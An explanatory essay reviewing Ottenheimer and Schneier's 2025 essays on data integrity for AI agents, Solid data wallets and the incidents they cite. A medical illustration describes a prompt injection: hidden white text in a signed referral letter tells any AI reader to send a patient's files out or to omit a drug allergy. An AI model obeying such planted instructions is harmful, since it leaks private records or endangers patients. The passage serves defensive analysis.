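# Davi Ottenheimer and Bruce Schneier on trust and integrity in AI agents

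## The authors, the three essays and what they mean by integrity

In 2025 the security practitioners Davi Ottenheimer and Bruce Schneier published three essays about what people's trust in an AI agent should rest on when it acts for them. Their answer is integrity. Roughly, they mean that the data an agent works from and the computation it performs are correct, that nobody has altered them without permission, and that someone can check. They say this most directly in the last essay, *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, where they write that the foundation of trust "isn't intelligence or efficiency—it's integrity."

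An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user. A chatbot asked for a travel plan writes one, and the user reads it before paying for anything. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), describes an agent that also books the trip. It goes through the booking sites, compares prices with what it has learned of the user's preferences and willingness to pay, and buys the tickets with stored payment details. Each step depends on data. If the stored passport name has a letter wrong, the agent will buy a ticket in the wrong name, and the traveler may find out at the airport.

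The word "integrity" comes from the CIA triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which computer security courses teach early. For a bank balance, confidentiality means that strangers can't read it, availability means that the account holder can see it when she needs to, and integrity means that the figure is right and nobody has tampered with it. Much of the difficulty in the joint essays comes from the difference between data being right and data not having been tampered with.

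### The authors and their employer

Schneier is the better known of the two. He is a cryptographer by background and has written 14 books, including *Click Here to Kill Everybody*. According to the biography on his site, Schneier on Security, more than 250,000 people read his blog and his newsletter, Crypto-Gram. He is a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and lectures in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. The University of Toronto's Munk School also lists him as an adjunct professor.

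Ottenheimer studied philosophy and political science and earned a master's degree in international history before working in security. IANS's profile *Davi Ottenheimer* describes three decades in the field, including work at Yahoo and as the first chief information security officer of the database company MongoDB. At MongoDB he worked on field-level encryption, which scrambles individual entries in a database so that even the people running the service can't read them. He co-wrote *Securing the Virtual Environment* (2012) and blogs at flyingpenguin.

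Ottenheimer and Schneier both worked for Inrupt when the essays came out. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, co-founded the company to build a business on Solid, his open protocol for keeping personal data in stores that users control. Schneier joined in 2019, as he recounts in *Privacy for Agentic AI*, a post on Schneier on Security, and then asked Ottenheimer to join. Inrupt sells a data wallet that runs on its Enterprise Solid Server. Biometric Update's *Inrupt enters growing digital wallet market with pitch from WWW inventor* describes the wallet as one that other organizations can put their own brand on. Schneier wrote in the same post that Inrupt was working on a wallet for AI agents to use, which it had begun calling an "agentic wallet."

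Schneier is still Inrupt's Chief of Security Architecture, according to Inrupt's leadership page and his profile at the Berkman Klein Center. Ottenheimer was Inrupt's Vice President of Trust and Digital Ethics in 2025, and its press page still gave him that title in the spring of 2026, but its leadership page did not list him. His IANS profile doesn't mention Inrupt and describes him as the founder of Ottenheimer GmbH, which helps companies prepare for quantum computers that could break today's encryption. He has probably left Inrupt, but these sources don't confirm it.

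The essays recommend technology that the authors' employer sells, some more strongly than others. One lists Solid among five open standards, another mentions it alongside the protocol behind the social network Mastodon, and the third is about Solid from its title onward. Schneier has been open about his job on his blog, but the two magazine essays name Solid without naming Inrupt. This commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it matters for the step from saying that agents need data someone can verify to saying that people should keep that data in wallets of this kind. The claim about agents doesn't depend on who sells the storage, so a reader can accept it without accepting the product.

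### What Ottenheimer argued before 2025

The essays don't specify which author contributed what, but Ottenheimer's earlier interviews show that he already had a worked-out position. During the pandemic he spoke to All Tech Is Human for its series *CHANGEMAKERS*, mostly about control. He said people need "an off button and a reset button for big data" and should be able to choose to be the authoritative source on data about themselves. He didn't call this integrity, but a person who can correct her own record has a remedy for false data as well as for snooping. He also joked about a digital assistant that would read his personal data store to find out how he takes his tea.

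Ottenheimer came closer to the later argument on *Reimagining the Internet*, a podcast hosted by the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman. In one example, a shopper asks a store about pink couches, and the store pitches pink chairs when the shopper returns the next day. With a personal data store built on Solid, he said, the shopper could correct that picture by explaining that the couches were for a parent. In another example, police pull the data recorder out of a wrecked car a year after a crash, and the court treats its braking data as indisputable, as if someone had seen the brake light come on the day before. He complained that people treat such data as authoritative without good reason.

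Ottenheimer was using the word "integrity" by 2022. On August 25 of that year, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he appeared on Paul's Security Weekly's *PSW #753* (2022), in a segment called *Data Integrity Lights the Way*. In his note about it on flyingpenguin, he described Solid as a way to "solve for data integrity" amid worry over "fakes" in a world that was quickly adopting AI.

### Three essays in five months

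The series opened on March 24, 2025 with *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computer scientists. Schneier is listed first on this one. Schneier and Ottenheimer wanted to persuade people who build systems to stop treating integrity controls as optional. They compare these controls to the certificates that let browsers set up secure connections, which were once a luxury for banks and are now something every site has. They call for new standards to do the same for integrity. A month later, Inrupt promoted the essay in a blog post, *Data Integrity* (2025), which gave both authors' job titles.

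*The Return to Identity-First Architecture* followed on the Inrupt blog on July 22, 2025, with Ottenheimer's name first. It presents Solid as the solution to the current state of digital identity, in which hundreds of companies hold contradictory profiles of the same person and the person can't correct them. It doesn't mention AI. The page also invites organizations to get in touch about becoming partners in an Inrupt release called Charlie.

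*The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* appeared on August 18, 2025, in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the largest engineers' association, again with Ottenheimer as first author. Schneier reposted it four days later as *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*. It is the fullest statement of their position. It sorts integrity into kinds and includes a sidebar of ten failures, from the Ariane 5 rocket to voice-cloning scams. Because English has no everyday word for a system with integrity, the essay also proposes reviving "integrous," a seventeenth-century adjective that the *Oxford English Dictionary* marks as obsolete. It seems to be the last piece the two wrote together on the subject, since Schneier's own list of his essays on integrity showed no later joint work as of August 2026.

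### Three definitions, and a false record that nobody altered

The authors define integrity differently in each essay. In the *Communications* essay, they start with stopping people from modifying data, which they call the security angle, then say integrity is much broader and includes accuracy, completeness and quality. They say data should come from a trustworthy source, have nothing important missing, and keep its meaning as it moves between formats. They count the undo button and the ability to restart a computer as primitive integrity measures.

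The Inrupt essay defines integrity as the accuracy, consistency and reliability of data throughout its life. The authors drop completeness from the list and instead ask that data be up to date, consistent across different systems, and verifiable as authentic.

The *Spectrum* definition begins somewhere narrower. Integrity there is a guarantee that nobody will modify data without authorization and that every transformation of it is open to checking. Accuracy comes back in the very next sentence, but as something integrity "focuses on," which is weaker than a guarantee. The authors then divide the subject into four:

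- Input integrity: the data entering a system is authentic and of good quality.
- Processing integrity: the system turns its inputs into outputs correctly.
- Storage integrity: data stays correct while a system stores or sends it.
- Contextual integrity: information flows only in ways that fit the setting it came from. A smart speaker that turns family conversations into advertising profiles breaks this rule even if it transcribes every word perfectly.

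That last kind stretches the term a long way. The speaker's data may be accurate and unaltered, and most people would call the company's misuse of it a privacy problem.

The definitions differ on whether a false record can have integrity. The Inrupt essay gives the example of a profile that describes someone as both a teenager and the parent of three teenagers. Suppose the person is a woman born in 1980, and a clerk at a data broker typed 2010. Nobody breaks into the broker's systems or changes the record afterward, and every backup matches the original. The broker could add a digital signature, a cryptographic mark showing who issued the data and that it has not changed since, and the signature would be valid. By the opening of the *Spectrum* definition, this record has integrity. By the other two definitions it doesn't, because the woman is 45. If her agent applies for an apartment and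 the landlord's software consults the record, the software would treat her as 15.

A consistency check would catch this error, since a 15-year-old can't have teenage children, but it wouldn't show whether the age or the children were wrong. If the clerk had mistakenly typed 1970, the check would have found nothing, because a 55-year-old woman can have three teenagers. To find that mistake, someone would have to look outside the database, for example at her birth certificate, or ask her.

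The definitions therefore call for different kinds of work. Software can detect whether a file has changed since somebody signed it, with little computation and near certainty. It can also compare records and flag contradictions, though with less certainty. Cryptography applied to a record can't establish whether the record is true, because that depends on facts outside it. Schneier makes much the same distinction in a 2025 essay he wrote alone, between integrity in a narrow sense (protection from tampering) and in a broad sense (correctness from collection to deletion). The joint essays don't keep the two senses separate, so readers have to check which one is meant. Fulfilling the promise of trustworthy agents requires integrity in the broad sense, which signatures alone don't provide.

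Some of Schneier's readers took "integrity" in the narrow sense of data that hasn't been altered. Commenting on the *Communications* essay at Schneier on Security, müzso wanted "authenticity" added to the title, arguing that integrity alone gives nobody a reason to trust the other party. Another reader, Gert-Jan, asked what use it was to know that information from an unknown source had arrived unaltered. Both are right about the narrow sense, but the authors had already included a trustworthy source in their definition, so the complaint is partly about a word that most security people understand narrowly. Other fields use it more broadly. Daniel Popescu, an automation engineer in the drug industry, commented under the August repost that his colleagues have long worked to data integrity rules known as ALCOA++. The acronym includes "accurate," and the plus signs add "complete" and "consistent,"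 so the authors' broad usage has a precedent in a regulated industry.

### Availability, confidentiality, integrity: the web in three stages

Ottenheimer and Schneier match each part of the CIA triad to a stage in the web's history. In Web 1.0, the web of the 1990s and early 2000s, organizations rushed to put their material online, and availability mattered most. Web 2.0 brought social media, online shopping and cloud services, which held a lot of personal data, so confidentiality became the main concern. They expect Web 3.0 to be a decentralized web in which people hold their own data and agents act on it, and in which integrity matters most. They compare this order to the needs of a house, where a roof matters first, then locks on the doors, and then whether the things inside are still in the state they should be.

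The scheme is rather too neat as history. It makes Web 2.0 the age of confidentiality, but the Inrupt essay describes the same period as years of privacy breaches and companies trading personal data without consent. The two accounts fit together only if confidentiality means keeping outsiders away from data that the platforms themselves were free to exploit. The web of those years also had some integrity protection. The secure connections that spread across it detect tampering in transit, and the authors count checks on network transmission as an integrity feature. The scheme holds up better if integrity is meant in the broad sense, because the web then lacked both assurance that data was right in the first place and a way for people to correct data about themselves.

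Readers complained more about the label "Web 3.0" than about the history. Under the Schneier on Security copy of the first essay, a reader called Staffan asked whether this was the third attempt at a Web 3. He said the name first referred to the semantic web, an effort dating from 1999 to make web pages meaningful to machines, and then, as "web3," to the blockchain projects that became popular around 2020. He added that Solid was established in 2016 and "popularized never." When the *Spectrum* essay went up in August, Tobias Maassen objected that Web 3.0 was the web of "crypto-fraud and grifters," and that AI would have to be Web 4.0.

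Maassen's objection is to the name, since the authors don't mean blockchain. Their idea is closer to the semantic web, which Berners-Lee championed. The "Li" and "D" in Solid stand for "linked data," the format the semantic web relied on, and in the *Spectrum* essay the authors praise data that lets a computer work out who did what to whom. Staffan made a stronger point than the one about numbering. He suspected that Solid was being linked to AI agents because agents were popular, much as web3 had been linked to gaming and virtual reality. Ottenheimer's record partly answers this, since he was linking Solid to AI fakes before ChatGPT existed. But it also gives the suspicion some support. One remedy can suit several problems, but Ottenheimer has proposed the same one for the power of the platforms in his pandemic interview, AI fakes in 2022 and AI agents in 2025.

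## The argument for verifiable data, and the controls the authors propose

Ottenheimer and Schneier never set their argument out in order. Pieced together from the two magazine essays, in the copies on Schneier on Security, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI agents will pay bills, coordinate work and run infrastructure with less and less human oversight. That was partly a forecast in 2025, and it has held up.
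2. People sometimes notice that a piece of data is wrong, while an agent may miss the warning signs. The authors assert this without comparing how often people and agents catch errors.
3. With nobody in between, a mistake in the data becomes an action, and other systems act on the result. Here the authors do describe a mechanism: a malicious agent with compromised keys impersonates a trusted one, and the systems that deal with it make bad decisions in turn. They offer no measurement for their claim that autonomous systems may make breaches "exponentially" worse.
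4. Errors can enter at any stage. In the *Communications* essay the authors go through the training data, the model, the running system and the output, and this is the best-argued step.
5. Trust in an agent must therefore rest on checks at every stage.
6. People who own their data will look after it, so they should hold it themselves.

The call for checks at every stage doesn't follow from the rest of the argument. Most people trust a pharmacist without inspecting the pharmacy's records, relying on the license and on being able to sue. A bank could let an agent pay bills of up to $100 and refund any payment the customer disputes, and customers might reasonably trust that arrangement even if the agent's data were poor. The authors could reply that reversing a payment is itself an integrity measure, since they count an undo button as one. But integrity would then cover nearly everything. Their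 conclusion is most convincing for actions nobody can reverse, such as giving a patient a drug.

The authors assume that people who own their data will look after it, as homeowners look after their property. But a homeowner can see when the roof leaks, while someone whose medical record lists the wrong blood type may not find out for decades, however much she cares. Owners can also have a reason to misstate their data, for example to hide debts. In the Inrupt essay, which Schneier reposted as *How the Solid Protocol Restores Digital Agency*, the authors present evidence that companies keep bad records about people, but they have none that people would keep better ones.

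### A control for each kind of integrity

For input integrity, the authors want systems to authenticate their sources, sensors to sign their readings, and software to compare data from several channels. To sign a reading, a sensor computes a short fingerprint of the data and combines it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the reading came from that sensor and hasn't changed. Comparing channels improves accuracy more than cryptography does, because a broken thermometer's readings also carry valid signatures and only a second thermometer would reveal the error.

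For processing integrity, Ottenheimer and Schneier propose formal verification, cryptographic protection of models, and monitoring for odd behavior. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. An engineer can specify that a dose calculator must multiply the patient's weight by the dose per kilogram and never exceed the maximum. Nobody has a comparable specification for "summarize this letter correctly," so with language models the method mostly applies to the software around the model. Ottenheimer and Schneier recommend it for "critical components." Cryptographic protection can show that a model is the one its maker released, but not that the model is free of flaws. Monitoring can catch a model's errors only after it has started making them.

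The proposals are strongest on storage integrity. A system can keep a fingerprint of every record and compute each new fingerprint partly from the previous one, so nobody can change an old record without breaking the chain of fingerprints. The authors also want data stored in several places and backed up rigorously. If someone changes a record, the fingerprints reveal the change and a backup supplies the earlier version, but neither corrects a mistake that was there from the start, like the data broker's.

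Helen Nissenbaum, whom the authors don't name, introduced contextual integrity as a theory of privacy in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argues that people judge a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what it is about and on what terms it passes. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's drinking, for example, but would break the norms of medicine by telling the patient's employer. The authors propose data-governance policies, limits that tie data to its intended purpose, and mechanisms to enforce them. The policies and purposes depend largely on institutions keeping their promises.

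The authors acknowledge that integrity controls have drawbacks, though they give no figures. The controls take computing power and can slow systems down, which is worst for systems that must respond in real time. AI systems also depend on many outside libraries and services, which give attackers many points of entry. Companies often prefer to ship early, and their developers may not know how to add such controls, especially to old systems. The authors list research that remains to be done, including ways to verify computation on encrypted data, yet write that "the tools for building systems with integrity already exist." Signatures and backups do exist, but tools for checking how a language model interprets its inputs do not.

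They also warn that quantum computers threaten current cryptography, which matters for a signature that must stay reliable for a patient's lifetime. NIST, the US standards agency, issued its first three standards for quantum-resistant cryptography in August 2024, two of them for digital signatures.

### How Solid controls access to data

An ordinary fitness app stores its customers' runs on the company's servers, and a customer who changes apps has to export the runs or lose them. With Solid, the customer chooses a host to store her runs, and any app she permits can read them or add to them. When an app requests a file, the server identifies the requester and checks the access rules for that file.

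Solid has two languages for those rules. The draft specification *Solid Protocol*, edited by Capadisli, Berners-Lee and colleagues, requires a server to support at least one of them. The simpler is the W3C Solid Community Group's *Web Access Control* (2022), or WAC. A WAC rule gives a person, a group or the public permission to read, write, append or control. A laboratory with only append permission can add a test result but can't see or delete the others. Control permission lets someone change the access rules.

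A rule in the group's *Access Control Policy (ACP)* can also specify the app, the service that vouches for the user's identity, and the type of credential the user must present. If one rule allows access and another denies it, access is denied. If Alice's AI agent logs in as Alice, a rule that lets her read her bank statements lets the agent read them too. Under ACP, she can add a rule that denies access to the agent's software and still read the statements in her banking app. WAC's editors left identifying the app as an open issue, so to block the agent under WAC she would have to give it its own identity, which Solid allows.

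Most developers use WAC. A member of the community group reported in *On Solid26 (WAC|ACP)* (2026), a message on a W3C mailing list, that a survey had found high adoption of WAC and low adoption of ACP. The editors of the guide to Solid26, the first bundled release of the Solid specifications, chose to recommend WAC and only mention ACP. Berners-Lee had argued for recommending both equally. Inrupt's server uses ACP, according to a former employee in an online exchange between bouncepaw and Tunru.

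The Solid protocol draft that Capadisli and colleagues edit carries a notice that it is neither a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the web's standards, nor on track to become one. But Schneier called Solid an "open W3C standard" in *Data Wallets Using the Solid Protocol* in 2024.

Access rules don't stop the owner of a data store from putting false claims in it. Peter Galbavy, commenting on the Inrupt essay at Schneier on Security, asked whether he could now call himself "an Admiral with a law degree." He could write that in his own wallet, but he couldn't produce the navy's signature. A verifiable credential is a set of claims that an issuer has signed in a standard format, so that software anywhere can check it. A decentralized identifier lets the issuer prove with a cryptographic key that it controls the identifier, without relying on one central registry. Whoever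 receives the credential still has to know that the identifier belongs to the navy, so somebody has to keep a trustworthy list of who controls which identifier.

### Running the model in sealed hardware

Access rules can't control what happens to a file after an agent has permission to read it, and the company running the AI model could keep a copy. Ottenheimer proposes running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a computer. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a TEE encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation. The data stays protected even if an attacker controls the operating system.

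Ottenheimer (2025) described how the parts connect in *Privacy Preserving Solid LLMs*, a slide deck for that year's Solid Symposium. The user's app first checks the TEE around Inrupt's Solid server and opens an encrypted channel to it. The server's TEE then checks a second TEE that contains the AI model, and the two exchange keys. The wallet's data moves only after these steps, and the answer comes back through the secured channel.

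Engineers call these checks attestation. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint. If the developers publish source code from which anyone can rebuild exactly the same program, an outsider can match the fingerprint to code she has read. Attestation therefore shows which code ran. If a language model misreads 5 mg as 50 mg, attestation confirms only that this particular model, unaltered, misread the dose.

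Ottenheimer conceded this in a W3C mailing-list thread, *Slides on technical implications for EU AI Act* (2025), where he wrote that the TEE "is only one step" and doesn't solve integrity errors or model bias. A reader of the *Communications* essay at Schneier on Security went further, arguing that clean data and documented provenance make no difference because generative models still produce some garbage and can't identify which part it is. The claim that data quality makes no difference is too strong, since a model whose input contains the wrong dose will do worse than one whose input contains the right dose. But the authors acknowledge in the essay that models can introduce errors "even with clean data," and most of their specific controls apply to the data.

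In the slides, Ottenheimer reported that the hardware's memory encryption added 15 to 20 percent overhead in tests, though vendors claimed less. With a single graphics processor, the setup could run models with up to about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model offered was Meta's Llama 3.3.

Ottenheimer was less restrained on his blog, flyingpenguin. His post *Solid TEE is the Antidote to Simon's Lethal AI Trifecta* responds to the programmer Simon Willison's warning about agents that can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Ottenheimer wrote that with Solid and a TEE, misconfiguration "becomes cryptographically impossible." Another version of the post has "constrained" in place of "impossible," and in it he adds that TEEs "aren't perfect." The softer wording is right, because hardware can enforce the permission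 a user gave but can't correct a mistake in it.

### An illustration: one medical record, four faults

In the Inrupt essay, a patient uses a data wallet to share only heart-related records with a cardiologist. The following illustration adds an AI agent. A woman with an irregular heartbeat takes 5 mg of bisoprolol a day. Her family doctor signs her medication list and a referral letter and puts them in her wallet, where she also keeps notes from a psychiatrist. Her agent books the cardiologist and sends the records. Software at the clinic checks the signatures, and a language model there writes a summary for the cardiologist.

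Suppose someone changes the dose to 50 mg after the doctor has signed. The fingerprint no longer matches, the signature check fails, and the clinic can ask for the original. The authors' controls handle this case best, but only if the agent forwards the signed list itself. If the agent instead copies the doses into the clinic's web form and types an extra zero, the signature check won't catch the error, because the doctor's signature doesn't cover the form.

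Now suppose the doctor typed 50 mg by mistake and signed it. The signature is valid, every backup matches, and a TEE would process the wrong number exactly as entered. Provenance helps afterward by showing who is responsible for the error. To catch it in time, the clinic needs either a software limit that flags 50 mg as far above the usual maximum, or a second source, such as the pharmacy's record of what it dispensed. If the doctor had mistakenly signed for 10 mg, an ordinary dose, only the second source would help.

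A hidden instruction in the referral letter is a harder case. Say a compromised template on the doctor's computer added an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system that reads the letter to send the patient's files to an outside address. The doctor signs without seeing it. The authors class prompt injection as a failure of input integrity, but this letter came from the doctor and nobody has altered it since, so it passes authentication. Access rules limit the damage, because an agent that can open only the heart records can't leak the psychiatric notes. In the design Ottenheimer described on his blog, data can't leave without the user's explicit consent, which would stop the theft if the patient reads the request and refuses it. Neither measure helps if the hidden text is instead an instruction for the clinic's model to leave a drug allergy out of the summary, because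 that attack doesn't require sending data anywhere it shouldn't go.

In the last case, the agent sends the psychiatric notes along with the heart records. This is a failure of contextual integrity, and signatures can't prevent it because every page is genuine and correct. An access rule that opens only the heart folder does prevent it, but if the patient has opened her whole medical folder to save time, the server will treat the transfer as authorized. ACP can require the recipient to present a cardiologist's credential, but purpose is not among its standard attributes, so a developer would have to add it. No access rule controls what the clinic does with its copy. Some psychiatric drugs also affect heart rhythm, and a narrow rule could keep the cardiologist from learning that the patient takes one. By protecting her privacy, the patient would then have left the cardiologist with a record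 that lacks integrity under the *Communications* definition, which requires that nothing important is missing.

### What Inrupt and others have built

In *Why Agentic Wallets™?* (April 2025), Inrupt's chief executive, John Bruce, announced that the company had built wallets from which an AI system can draw personal data under the user's control. Two weeks later Schneier described the same technology more cautiously, saying demos were running "at least in its early stages." By November 2026 Inrupt's product page, *Agentic Wallets*, listed a server that connects wallets to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside data. It also listed processing in TEEs and support for several agents working together.

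Visa was the most prominent partner. Bruce (2025) wrote in *Standards for Agentic Commerce* that the companies had worked together for over two years and completed a proof of concept. They were setting up a test environment inside Visa where merchants, banks and AI companies could try the wallets. The outcome is unclear. The Paypers' *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for agentic payments* doesn't name Inrupt among the partners in a 2026 pilot, but its list was incomplete and the pilot was for a different Visa product.

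Inrupt's main effort in 2026 has been Charlie, an assistant that Berners-Lee sketched in *Charlie works for Bob* (2017). When a user asks a chatbot a question, Charlie picks out the relevant data from her vault, disguises personal details and asks for her consent before any data leaves the vault. In *Charlie*, Bruce (2026) told banks in June that the technology was "already built," though Inrupt was still looking for partners to release it. Inrupt said on its *Meet Charlie* page that people would "soon" get it through organizations they already trust.

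The disguise fits poorly with the joint essays' emphasis on integrity. In July 2026 Inrupt promoted it in *The feature that makes Charlie "the most interesting thing in tech"*, which quotes Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*. Thompson was delighted by the idea of feeding false data to a language model, but described a trade-off between privacy and the quality of the answer. Changing a name does not make the answer worse, but changing an age or a dose could produce bad medical advice. Charlie respects integrity if the word only means that nobody alters data without authorization, since the user consents, but if integrity means accuracy, it deliberately gives some up.

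Charlie also changes who looks after the data. Robin, a reader of the Inrupt essay at Schneier on Security, regularly helps three people who have shopped online for years but can't cope with two-factor authentication or a password manager. Another reader, Shashank Yadav, predicted that most people would hand a personal data store to a third party. Inrupt's plan in effect accepts this, since a bank or other institution controls the vault and the customer controls consent. This is probably more realistic than expecting everyone to run a data store, but it weakens the homeowner comparison, because the customer is more like a tenant. Charlie tells Bob in Berners-Lee's sketch that it works for him, whereas Bruce told the banks that it works for "both the bank and the consumer."

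Solid has had more success with governments than its critics acknowledge. The Open Data Institute, which became Solid's steward in 2024 and so has an interest in its success, reports that the company Athumi uses it to host the data of 6.5 million citizens in Flanders. That is nearly the region's whole population, so the figure probably reflects a government decision more than individuals choosing a data wallet. The institute also lists health-service pilots in Greater Manchester and projects in the US construction industry. It describes people and organizations using Solid to share records, and mentions AI agents only in its plans for the future.

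## The failures the authors cite, checked against the record

Ottenheimer and Schneier support their argument mostly with incidents. The *Spectrum* essay, as it appears on Schneier on Security, has ten in its sidebar and three more in its body.

| Incident | Kind of integrity failure, according to the authors | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 rocket (1996) | Processing | None |
| Mars Climate Orbiter (1999) | Processing | None |
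| US-Canada blackout (2003) | Processing | None |
| Microsoft's Tay chatbot (2016) | Processing | A chatbot repeated offensive messages |
| Boeing 737 MAX (2018) | Input | None |
| SolarWinds hack (2020) | Storage | None |
| Facebook outage (2021) | Input | None |
| Halt to US flights (2023) | Storage | None |
| ChatGPT data leak (2023) | Storage | Software around a chatbot failed |
| Midjourney bias (2023) | Contextual | An image generator produced biased pictures |
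| Prompt injection (2023 onward) | Input | Attackers hijacked AI assistants |
| CrowdStrike outage (2024) | Processing | None |
| Voice-clone scams (2024) | Input and processing | Scammers used AI to imitate relatives |

Five of the thirteen sidebar entries involve AI. Only the entry on prompt injection involves anything like an agent acting for a user, and it describes a type of attack without naming a case. Agents were new in August 2025, so the authors had few agent failures to cite, but their claims about agents therefore rest on an analogy with rockets, power grids and databases. The *Communications* essay, also on Schneier on Security, has less to check because it mentions biased hiring systems, fatal decisions by autonomous vehicles and flawed medical recommendations without identifying any of them.

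### A rocket and a power grid

The authors describe the Ariane 5 failure as an overflow. The software tried to fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits, the corrupted data caused violent course corrections, and the rocket destroyed itself. This account is accurate but omits several causes that the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board identified in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The number came from a routine, kept from Ariane 4, that aligns the guidance unit before launch and serves no purpose after liftoff. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew too large. The guidance unit detected the error and shut down, as its specification required. Its backup, running identical software, had shut down 72 milliseconds earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

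Formal verification, the authors' main remedy for processing failures, might not have saved the rocket. Engineers had already looked for this type of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three, including the fatal one, because they believed those values could never get large enough to matter. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so a proof could have rested on the same mistaken belief. Signed readings wouldn't have helped, because the diagnostic message came from the right unit. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. In *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA promised to run such tests and to keep the processor running when it detects a fault.

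The 2003 blackout is a better case for the authors than their one-sentence account suggests. They write that it affected 55 million people "when a control-room process failed to refresh properly" and cost more than $6 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that it affected about 50 million people and cost the US between $4 billion and $10 billion. The process that failed was the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. It locked up at 2:14 p.m., and the operators didn't begin to suspect it for more than 90 minutes, though on a normal day they would have seen scores of routine alarms in that time.

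Meanwhile three high-voltage lines failed after touching trees that FirstEnergy had not trimmed. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the grid's reliability council, NERC, objected to explanations like the authors'. It blamed the decisions of people and organizations, not "inanimate events" such as a failed alarm processor. But it also listed the lack of any system for detecting alarm failure as a cause, and judged that removing any one cause could have prevented the blackout. So the monitoring for odd behavior that the authors recommend was one of the things missing. NERC also found a failure that the authors could have cited but didn't. The regional coordinator was watching the grid with outage data not designed for real-time use. With current data, it could have spotted a looming overload by 3:10 p.m., an hour before the collapse. This was an integrity failure by the Inrupt essay's definition,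 which requires data to be up to date.

### Faults that got past existing controls

The CrowdStrike outage shows how little protection against tampering can do when the original is faulty. The authors blame a "faulty software update" that contained a logic error and hadn't been fully tested. A reader of the August repost on Schneier on Security objected that the company had sent a definition file, and that the faulty software was already on the machines. The reader is right. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the file as "configuration data" and separate from the AI models in the same product.

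CrowdStrike's security program used files that listed patterns of suspicious activity to look for. Their format had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every file accepted anything in the last field. On July 19, 2024, a new file required a comparison with the 21st value. The program read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. The logic error was in a separate tool that checks new files before release, which was built on the assumption that there would be 21 values. The authors are partly right about testing, since CrowdStrike had not run the new file through the part of the program that would read it. It also had not released the file in stages.

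CrowdStrike already had several of the controls the authors recommend. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) explains that the company's program confirms it is talking to a genuine CrowdStrike server and compares each file's fingerprint with the expected one. The faulty file presumably passed both checks, since the computers loaded it. Proving that the program could never read beyond its list would have prevented the crash, so the case supports formal verification much more than signatures.

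The halt to US flights in January 2023 also involved a system with backups. Writing two and a half years later, the authors attribute it to "a corrupted database file." The FAA (2023) gave the same explanation on the day of the halt, when it traced the outage to a damaged file. But eight days later the agency reported that contractors had unintentionally deleted files while fixing the synchronization between the main database and a backup.

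The FAA system that sends pilots safety notices had three backup databases in two cities, according to *Written Statement Of Billy Nolen, Acting Administrator Federal Aviation Administration*. Tamper detection, one of Ottenheimer and Schneier's remedies for storage failures, would have added little, because technicians knew overnight that something was wrong. They switched to a backup and still had trouble. Afterward the FAA added a delay before changes reach a backup, so that bad data can't spread to it, and required a second person to be present during database work. The delay is the kind of backup procedure Ottenheimer and Schneier want. They don't mention that the FAA grounded planes to "validate the integrity of flight and safety information." This helps their case, because the agency gave up availability for about two hours when it couldn't be sure its data was right.

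### A privacy leak with an integrity fix

The sidebar classifies the ChatGPT leak of March 2023 as a storage integrity failure, in which users found other people's chats in their accounts "with no way to prove the conversations weren't theirs." Most people would call the leak a breach of confidentiality, as Ottenheimer did at the time in flyingpenguin's *Privacy Violations Shutdown OpenAI ChatGPT and Beg Investigation*.

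According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, a bug let some users see the titles of another user's chats and possibly the first message of a new one. It may also have exposed payment details, though not full card numbers, of 1.2 percent of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window. The bug was in a library that fetched data from a temporary store. If someone canceled a request at the wrong moment, the response stayed in the connection, and the next person to use that connection could receive it.

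The authors' label has some basis, because their storage category includes data in transit and the system did deliver the wrong record. OpenAI's fix included an extra check that the data returned belongs to the person asking, which is an integrity control. But the harm was that strangers saw private information. An engineer who filed the incident only under integrity would understand the bug but might miss the reason to tell the people affected.

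### The other incidents in the sidebar

The authors' remedies fit some of the remaining cases well. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because one program produced thrust figures in pound-seconds and another read them as newton-seconds. The authors recommend data formats that make meaning explicit, and labeling each figure with its unit would have exposed the mismatch. On the 737 MAX, the flight-control software relied on one sensor although the plane had two, so comparing input channels could have stopped it from pushing the nose down.

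Digital signatures, which the authors call the cornerstone of an AI system with integrity, have a weaker record. They might have helped against voice cloning if phones could verify callers, although a scammer can always claim to be calling from a borrowed phone. In the SolarWinds case, hackers corrupted the process that packaged the software, so their code was already in the product when the company signed it, and the signature was valid. The command that took down Facebook was a mistake, and signing it would only have identified who issued it. None of the thirteen incidents depended on whether people kept their own data in a wallet.

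### Breonna Taylor and the data brokers

The Solid essay, also on Schneier on Security, cites a different set of cases as evidence that bad personal data hurts people. The most serious is the death of Breonna Taylor, whom police shot in her Louisville apartment in March 2020. Ottenheimer and Schneier write that officers executed a warrant "on the wrong house based on bad data," because faulty intelligence connected her address to a suspect who lived elsewhere.

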